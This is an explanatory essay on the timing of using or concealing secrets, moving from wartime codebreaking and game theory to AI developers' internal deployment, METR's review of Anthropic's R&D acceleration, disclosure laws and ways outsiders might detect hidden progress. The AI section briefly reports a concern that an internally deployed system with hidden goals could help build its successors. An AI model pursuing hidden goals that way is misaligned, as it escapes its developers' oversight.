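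Moscow was getting some of the decrypts anyway. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, smuggled out German messages, including some about preparations for the Battle of Kursk. Historians disagree about how much these helped the Soviet army. The limits on who could see Ultra did not stop Cairncross, because he was cleared to handle it. Britain therefore ran much of the risk of sharing the secret with the Soviet Union, but without the common security rules that the Americans had agreed to.

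## What the cases share, and when holding back pays

The Allies revealed most of their wartime secrets themselves, by using them openly or publishing them. The table compares the main cases. It includes one German secret, the reading of Allied convoy messages, because the Germans protected it badly.

| Secret | Hidden from | How the enemy could learn of it | What restraint cost | How the secrecy ended |
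|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and air force Enigma | Germany, Italy | Attacks with no ordinary explanation | Extra flights, delays, bombing of decoy targets | Winterbotham's book, 1974 |
| Naval Enigma | Germany | Sinkings at remote meeting places | Some attacks on refuelling U-boats, though a shortage of ships prevented more | The same |
| Purple | Japan | A careless reader or an intercepted copy | The commanders in Hawaii went without it | Hearings in Congress, 1945 |
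| JN-25 | Japan | Newspapers, gossip, the Yamamoto ambush | A failed case against the *Chicago Tribune* | The same |
| Proximity fuze | Germany, Japan | One intact dud | Ground troops fought without it until December 1944 | The Allies fired it over land |
| Window | Germany | The first use | Perhaps 200 bombers or more | The RAF dropped it over Hamburg, 1943 |
| Cavity magnetron | Germany | A crashed aircraft | Some months of American production in 1940 | The Germans found one near Rotterdam, 1943 |
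| German reading of convoy messages | The Allies | Orders to U-boats | Little, because officers often ignored the rules | The Americans found proof in Enigma decrypts, 1943 |

No surviving record shows that Germany or Japan worked out from Allied attacks that the Allies were regularly reading their main ciphers. The Germans, however, lost a source of their own by sending U-boats details that could only have come from Allied messages.

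Hiding the reason for an attack usually took only a reconnaissance flight, a few hours' delay or some bombs on a neighbouring factory. Hiding decrypts from people on the same side probably did more harm. Kimmel and Short had to guess what officials in Washington knew, a convoy commander ignored a detour that might have saved his tankers, and French generals spent months disputing accurate estimates.

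The fuze and Window were exceptions, because the Allies could keep them secret only by not using them where the enemy might recover them. Soldiers and airmen went without their protection in the meantime. The Allies released both for use when Germany had become less able to copy them or to benefit from doing so.

### Disguise, luck and enemy error

The best evidence that a disguise worked is that enemy officers believed it. In January 1943 Dönitz attributed the convoys' new routes to a decision to scatter them. German investigators also accepted that Allied reports on U-boat positions came from direction finding, as the Allies had intended.

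Luck mattered more after the *Tribune*'s Midway story, because anyone could buy the paper. Enemy error mattered most in August 1943, when the German naval staff rejected a largely correct warning from Washington.

The secrets survived, but this doesn't prove that the risk of exposure was small. At least eight incidents gave an enemy good reason to suspect its ciphers: the loss of the supply ships in June 1941, the Cape Verde meeting, the *Tribune* story, the attack on the Tunisia convoy in March 1943, the report on silent U-boats that April, Yamamoto's death, the warning from Washington, and the Indian Ocean sinkings of 1944. If each had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a source, the Allies would still have had a 43 per cent chance of getting through all eight (0.9⁸). With a 30 per cent risk each time, their chance would have been 6 per cent, so very high risks are unlikely.

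### Waiting for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treats cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it may reveal it. The holder knows the current stakes but not future ones. In Axelrod's model, the holder's best policy is to set a threshold and act only when the stakes reach it.

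Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game. The following rules reproduce his results. On each turn, a player rolls a die and decides whether to use his secret. If he uses it, he wins the number rolled in dollars, but the game has an even chance of ending. If he holds back, he loses half that amount.

| The player uses the secret on | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Any roll | $7.00 |
| 2 or more | $7.80 |
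| 3 or more | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $8.00 |
| 5 or more | $6.00 |
| 6 only | –$3.00 |

A player who waits for a 3 or more can expect to use the secret twice before the game ends. He wins an average of $4.50 each time, or $9 in all. He also holds back once on average, which costs him 75 cents and leaves $8.25. If he waits for a 6, he wins more each time but loses far more while waiting.

An officer who saves every decrypt for a decisive battle makes the same mistake as the player who waits for a 6. Ships sink while he waits, and the enemy may change ciphers before the battle. Axelrod also points out that the stakes depend on how relevant the secret is to the event. Intelligence about tanks is worth little even in an important air battle.

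Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an adversary just when the stakes become large. An adversary who follows the model's threshold rule behaves predictably when the stakes are small and saves surprises for when they are large. A quiet month in the Atlantic was therefore poor evidence for the Germans that Enigma was safe.

### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to secret methods of breaking into computer systems. A method's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does use it now.

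Let q be the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold and G the average gain when they do. A gain next year is worth only a fraction w of the same gain today. The value of the secret is then

V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

The first part covers years when the holder uses the secret and the second covers years when he waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

The holder should act when today's stakes are greater than (P − S) × wV. This is the earlier break-even rule, with P − S as the added chance of losing the secret. It improves on the earlier version by basing V on how long the secret would last and how often a good opportunity would arise, rather than on a guess about the rest of the war.

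Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a die, with w at 0.9. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the best policy is to use the secret on a roll of 3 or more, and the secret is worth 5.77. The expected loss from using it is (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.9 × 5.77, or about 2.1, which is slightly more than the gain from using it on a roll of 2.

| Persistence | Stealth | Best time to use the secret | Value |
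|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Always | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | On 3 or more | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | On 2 or more | 6.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Always | 9.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | On 4 or more | 7.69 |

Persistence and stealth both make a secret more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. A long-lasting secret can be held for a better opportunity, but there is no need to hold one that survives being used, because it will still be available when that opportunity comes.

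Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the best threshold rises from a roll of 3 to 4. If the stakes never change, the holder should use the secret at once and keep using it for as long as it works.

American submarine attacks on Japanese freighters came close to this last case. One freighter was worth about as much as another, and a torpedo attack revealed little about the codebreaking behind it, so Lockwood had little reason to save his decrypts for later. The Yamamoto ambush had much lower stealth and needed much higher stakes to justify it. The fuze had high stealth over water and almost none over land, so the Combined Chiefs were right to set different thresholds for the two.

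Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm relied on four unknown software flaws, and Iran might have fixed any of them by chance, so its persistence was probably low. But it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. In the model, low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favor early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

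Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved its power over rare earth exports for a bigger dispute instead of using it in 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which are needed for electronics and of which it supplied 97 per cent of world exports. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat as effectively again. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a bigger dispute would come before other countries reduced their dependence for some other reason.

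Persistence also depends on how many others are looking for the same thing. Axelrod and Iliev expect that as the market in software flaws grows, each flaw will be less likely to stay secret and its holder will be more likely to use it soon. During the war, the Germans had already invented Window, so the British protected less than they thought with each month they delayed using it.

### Showing a secret in peacetime

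A holder may gain by revealing his secret to an opponent as well as by using it, but these models include only the gains from use. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet weapon that should have deterred an attack fails to do so because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine this choice in long peacetime rivalries. Revealing a military secret may bring political advantages but may also help the rival prepare against it. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it is not unique and if the rival may be unable to counter it. A state with a second way of doing the same job loses less if the rival counters the first.

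Ultra fails both tests, because the Allies had no equally good substitute for it and Germany could have countered it by changing its machines and procedures. Announcing Ultra would not have frightened Hitler into stopping the war either. The fuze is harder to classify, because Germany would have found it very hard to make but much easier to jam.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal part of a capability, for example by showing that its missiles reach a certain distance while keeping their technical details secret. This would have worked better for the fuze than for Ultra. The Allies could have claimed to have a better shell without explaining it, although even the claim would have encouraged German engineers to keep trying. With Ultra, the mere fact that the Allies were reading Enigma was the most damaging thing Germany could have learned.

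Holmes also warns that forces that cannot practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. The US Navy avoided this by training its gunners before it introduced the fuze in the Atlantic. Most field gunners in the Ardennes had much less chance to learn how to use it.

Revealing a weapon may also help others build it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate this risk with Green and Long. The American airmen's fear of a German fuze was an early example of this concern.

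### A repeated game with one informed player

Axelrod's models treat the opponent as a fixed risk, while in game theory the opponent can watch, learn and respond. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out the relevant theory between 1965 and 1968, during research on arms control negotiations, in papers that Aumann and Maschler later collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Renault's survey of the same name (2018) includes the example of a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's communications.

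In the simplest version, two players play the same game over and over. The game is in one of two equally likely states, A or B, and the state never changes. Only the row player knows which one. In every round he chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. Each then sees the other's choice. The table gives the row player's winnings, which the column player loses.

| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
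|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, the row player should choose Top in A and Bottom in B. The column player does not know the state, so he has an even chance of losing 1 whichever column he picks. The row player therefore wins 1/2 on average, twice the 1/4 he could expect if he did not know the state either.

But the row player's choice reveals the state, so from the second round on, the column player chooses Right in A and Left in B, and the row player wins nothing more.

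The row player can instead ignore what he knows and toss a coin between Top and Bottom. The column player then learns nothing. They land on the cell worth 1 one time in four on average, so the row player wins 1/4 a round for as long as the game lasts.

It is even better to toss the coin until the last round and then use the knowledge, when the column player has no time left to respond. Over n rounds this yields

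(n − 1) × 1/4 + 1/2 = (n + 1)/4

| Rounds | Use it at once | Never use it | Save it for the last round | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

The last column comes from *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011), which analyses the same game with payoffs ten times as large. In games of four or more rounds, the row player can do slightly better by revealing a little of his knowledge before the end.

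If each 1 becomes minus 1, the row player can avoid the losing cell by choosing Bottom in A and Top in B. The column player soon works out the state, but knowing it does not help him, because every cell in the row player's chosen row is 0. The row player should therefore use his knowledge fully from the start, since tossing a coin to hide it would lose him 1/4 a round without gaining anything.

The two games differ in whether the column player can use what he learns. Aumann and Maschler turned this into a general result. Let p be the probability the column player assigns to state A. If the row player never uses his knowledge, the first game is worth p(1 − p) a round to him. That is 1/4 when p is 1/2, but only 3/16 when p is 1/4 or 3/4, so he loses by letting that belief shift from 1/2. Under the same condition, the second game is worth −p(1 − p), which is −1/4 when p is 1/2 and 0 when p is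 0 or 1, so he gains by revealing everything.

For any game of this type, picture a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of this value against p. In a very long game, the average payoff the informed player can secure is the height of the string at the starting belief. He should reveal nothing more if the string touches the graph at the current belief, but if it runs above the graph there, he should reveal enough to move the belief to one of the points where they touch.

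Sometimes a player does best by revealing part of what he knows. In one of Renault's examples, only the row player knows whether the state is A or B, and the column player has three choices. The top row gives the row player 4, 0 and 2 in state A, and 0, 4 and –2 in state B. The bottom row gives him 4, 0 and –2 in A, and 0, 4 and 2 in B. Revealing everything or nothing guarantees him only 0 in the long run. He does better by choosing a row before the first round and playing it every time. He chooses Top with probability 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, and otherwise Bottom. A column player who sees Top thinks A is 75 per cent likely, and his three choices give the row player 3, 1 and 1 on average. By leaving some doubt, the row player has secured an average of at least 1 a round.

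Attacks based on decrypts resemble the first game. If Germany had understood the advantage, it could have taken it away, so the Allies had reason to give up some gains to keep it. Releasing the fuze to field artillery in December 1944 resembles saving a secret for the last rounds, because the Germans had little time left to copy it. The fuze at sea was closer to the second game. A Japanese pilot who knew about it still had to fly through the shells, and Japan never found a way to jam the fuze. The bombing of extra factories in March 1945 resembles partial revelation, because the Americans also attacked targets they had not identified from decrypts.

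People find it hard to hide what they know even in a laboratory. Jacquemet and Koessler had 33 pairs of participants play the first game for a few euros at the University of Strasbourg. In the two-round version, informed players could have averaged 3.75 points a round but averaged only 3.14, and their opponents guessed the state more often than they should have been able to. The informed players still did better than a separate group who knew nothing and averaged 2.50. The American Ultra officers had the same difficulty with commanders who wanted to act at once, although the stakes were far higher.

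### What the models leave out

No wartime commander knew which round would be the last. Suppose each round of the first game has a 10 per cent chance of ending it. Never using the knowledge then yields 2.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for using it at once. But a player who waits for a round that is clearly the last may never get one. After 1945, Britain had another reason to wait, because it expected to play similar games against other countries.

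The theory is also about very long games. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend part of it to other ways of scoring a game, but only those in which no finite number of rounds can change the final score. A few bad months in the Atlantic might have decided the war, so the Allies could not treat early losses as unimportant.

Cover stories break another assumption, that the opponent sees exactly what the informed player did. A U-boat captain who met no convoy could not tell whether the Allies had moved one. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) studies games against a series of short-lived opponents. If they observe past actions imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more than he could against a single long-lived opponent. The German investigators of 1941 were roughly like these short-lived opponents, because they explained each incident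 separately.

The informed player may also be unsure what his opponent believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that Aumann and Maschler's results then no longer hold, and that the game generally has no single value that both players can guarantee. The Allies were often unsure what Germany suspected, although they sometimes learned this from decrypts.

Finally, the column player in these games updates his beliefs correctly, which requires knowing how his opponent would behave in each state, as Renault notes. German officers did not know how the Allies would have routed convoys without decrypts, and they also made mistakes with the evidence they had.

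Bolder use of a secret is more worthwhile against an opponent who reasons badly. Suppose the row player in the first game uses his knowledge every round, and the column player has only a 10 per cent chance of understanding after each one. Over ten rounds, the row player can expect to win about 3.3, against 2.75 if he saves his knowledge for the end. If the column player's chance of understanding is 20 per cent, the row player can expect only about 2.2 from using his knowledge every round. The Allies could not measure this chance, and a commander who had got away with several careless attacks might easily have thought it lower than it was.

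## What AI developers keep internal and what they disclose

An AI company can use a new model itself for months before outsiders know much about it, whereas wartime commanders had to use their secrets within sight of the enemy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

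### Why the strongest models stay inside

In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Delaney and Acharya write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each kept the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini inside the company for months before release. They approve of this because staff use the time to test the models for dangerous abilities and fix faults.

A delay can also protect a lead over competitors. If a model can do part of a researcher's job, selling it helps rivals do their research faster. In 2025 Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that nobody outside the company could use.

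Stix and colleagues thought this incentive would grow. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in an AI company, so the first company to automate their work can pull further ahead of the others and then has even less reason to share the system. Stix and colleagues expected companies to use more of their best systems only internally, perhaps for as long as the systems were in service. They based this forecast on companies' incentives and acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about what companies were doing. But companies also have a strong reason to release their models, because they need revenue from customers to pay for computing power.

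The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards than the public one and more access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly let a system with hidden goals help build its successors. They also worry that a company could gain great economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Delaney and Acharya are more concerned about theft. A spy who steals an internal model gets it months before a rival could study the public version, and a company that keeps its best model from customers has not necessarily secured it against a foreign government.

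Two recent examples show how large the gap between internal and public models can be. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians can judge the manuscripts without access to the model, but can't tell from them how much it speeds up OpenAI's own AI research.

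### What the companies say about AI acceleration

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public tests of AI models cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also cautioned that this figure overstates the productivity gain, and said that human review of the code had become a bottleneck.

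Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the average researcher's output. He assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before and that programs had not become wordier, which is doubtful when an AI can write long programs very easily. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

On 17 September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had classified the tasks involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at AL4 in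 August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not an increase in speed, so the company may gain little time if Claude leads many tasks that people used to finish quickly. Anthropic also drew the figure from its own records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, which gives a better idea of the scale of internal deployment.

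Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour.

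OpenAI's evidence that its agents succeed is more mixed than its evidence that they are used. Success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had more computing power. OpenAI expected its overall progress to be slower than the individual figures might suggest.

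*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called both for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to play it down to regulators, so their figures could be too high or too low.

| Claim | Who measured it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
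| Eight times as much code merged per day | Anthropic | Kwa analysed the published figure |
| Claude leads 26 per cent of AI research and development | Anthropic, using its own models | None reported |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI, partly using an AI classifier | None reported |
| AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | METR read the private version of the report |
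| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using Anthropic's data | The public cannot see most of the key evidence |

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models, with a section on automated research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small, too coarse and poorly framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

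In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

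The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the line. This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

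### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

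In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

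This acceleration is hard to see from outside. Three of the models METR learned about had finished training between July and October but were still unreleased; The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that anyone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

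Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If that means 80 per cent of the *extra* progress, Anthropic would have been improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised this to 2. AI's own contribution would then be a factor of

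2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although headlines in November made the two sound contradictory.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The overall gain is

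1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR.

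Readers of the assessment are in a similar position to the French officers of 1944, who received sound American estimates of German strength without the decrypts behind them. The Americans could not admit that they were withholding anything, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on the material removed.

### What companies have to report

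According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Governments have begun to require some reporting, though mostly about the dangers of AI rather than the speed of its development. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most could apply to internal use, because "deploy" did not have to mean public release.

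California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others.

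New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, but mainly for models they put on the European market. Its introductory text exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that only does AI research, but a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the company's next product.

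A developer might mention faster research in a risk assessment under these laws, but only if it considers the speedup dangerous. OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and says it will keep publishing its own figures in the meantime.

Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary. METR's assessment was separate and had begun earlier, but McCandlish cited it as an example of what such evaluators could do. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

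## What the wartime cases imply for hidden AI acceleration

If Germany had learned that the Allies were reading Enigma, it could have changed its machines and made the advantage worthless. With AI acceleration, where AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of the work, a company that had doubled its research speed would still be working twice as fast after a competitor found out. But competitors could then copy its methods, spies could steal its models, its own government could restrict the work, and a hostile state could try to sabotage it.

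The rule for using a secret can allow for this. Let d be the share of the secret's future value that the holder would lose on discovery. Let H, as with the fuze, be the harm a rival could do with his own copy. The holder should act when

G > Δp × (dV + H)

Discovery would have destroyed nearly all of Ultra's value, so d was close to one. In the example of the tanker without a cover story, the expected loss of 20 units outweighed the gain of 8. If discovery destroyed only a fifth of the value and H were zero, the expected loss would be 4 units and the attack would make sense. An AI developer with that little to lose from discovery could sell products and publish results fairly freely. But if it expected its government to close the project, d would again be close to one, and it would have as much reason for secrecy as Bletchley Park had.

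Secrecy could also lengthen a lead. Suppose a company does research s times as fast as before and hides this for h months, after which its rivals need L months to catch up with its speed. If they work at the old speed until then, the company's lead grows by

(s − 1) × (h + L)

months of ordinary progress. With s at 2 and L at 6, the company gains 6 months by announcing the speed-up at once and 18 by hiding it for a year. But this assumes that rivals start trying only when they hear of the success. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying already, so neither would have gained nearly as much by staying silent. The British were in a similar position with Window, which the Germans had already invented.

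### The speed-up, the methods and the software flaws

The speed-up itself is most like the proximity fuze at sea, which worked just as well against pilots who knew about it. A competitor who knows that another company's research runs twice as fast cannot slow that research down. A government has more options, since it can pass laws at home or order sabotage abroad.

The methods behind the speed-up may be much easier to copy. A better training method that a researcher could explain in a paragraph would be like Window, which any factory could copy. If the method needed hundreds of thousands of chips, a rival would be more like the Germans with a captured fuze, able to understand it but not to mass-produce it. A stolen model is closer to the captured cavity magnetron, except that a thief with enough chips could run many copies without building anything.

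A rival may also discover a method independently. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of GCHQ, the successor to the Bletchley Park organisation. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and kept it private for years before outsiders described it. A good enough AI could in principle find such technical secrets unaided. As rivals' models improve, a hidden method will probably stay exclusive for less time, which is a reason to use it early.

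The closest match to Enigma is an undisclosed software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder into a computer system. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a fix, and the intruder loses access to every machine that installs it. But the Allies did not depend on Enigma themselves, whereas rival governments run much of the same software, so a state that keeps a flaw secret in order to spy also leaves its own hospitals and power stations exposed to anyone else who finds it. Delaney and Acharya, writing in AI Frontiers, suggest letting cybersecurity firms use new models to find and fix flaws in the months before the public gets access to those models. This is usually a better use of the knowledge for an AI developer, which has no need to spy.

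| What the developer hides | Closest wartime secret | What a rival could do after discovering it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of its research | Proximity fuze at sea | Little directly, though a government could restrict or sabotage the work |
| A simple method | Window | Copy it quickly |
| A method that needs vast computing power | Proximity fuze on land | Understand it, but copy it slowly |
| A trained model | Cavity magnetron | Run it at once, given enough chips |
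| A software vulnerability | Enigma | Correct the flaw and end the advantage |

### Results that would need an innocent explanation

A company hiding its acceleration would need cover stories for products that arrived too early, unexpected discoveries, or profits too large to have come from its known business.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its research speed doubles. Each release should then contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and outside testers would probably notice. If the company released only part of the improvement, progress would seem to continue at the old rate, but customers would get a weaker product and a competitor might overtake it. Like leaving the tanker alone, this would give up an advantage to protect a secret. Public models can also lag behind internal ones without any plan to deceive, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

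A company hiding AI acceleration could credit its faster progress to more computing power, much as direction finding served as cover for Ultra. The explanation would be plausible because more computing power does speed up AI research and companies are buying a lot of it. METR needed Anthropic's private data to rule out computing power as the cause.

A mathematician might believe that a gifted colleague wrote one surprising proof, but not that the colleague wrote hundreds of manuscripts like those OpenAI openly credited to its unreleased model. Unusual trading profits would be harder to interpret, because trading firms routinely keep their methods secret.

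The Allies told their cover stories to an enemy, but a company that gave a false reason for its progress would be misleading its investors and customers, and perhaps its regulators. It could therefore face lawsuits or prosecution.

### What outsiders could observe

The most advanced AI needs buildings that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and a state that worked hard at concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

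It is easier to find out who owns advanced AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Outsiders have other leads too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of firms that supply specialised equipment to data centres, along with news reports and social media. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the electricity grid as well, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A state might avoid using the grid by running a reactor like those on aircraft carriers.

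None of this shows what the chips are doing. From above, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to run automated researchers. Similarly, direction finding could locate a U-boat but not reveal its captain's orders.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold also doubts that chips and data centres are reliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can produce sudden gains. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on the model than American companies spent on their leading models, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

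*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that bear more directly on acceleration. The table lists four, each with ordinary explanations that could also account for the result.

| Sign of acceleration | Another possible cause | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power goes to running AI models inside the company | Staff use AI for ordinary office work | The company, and outsiders roughly |
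| The company employs fewer AI researchers | It is cutting costs or losing staff to competitors | Outsiders, from public sources |
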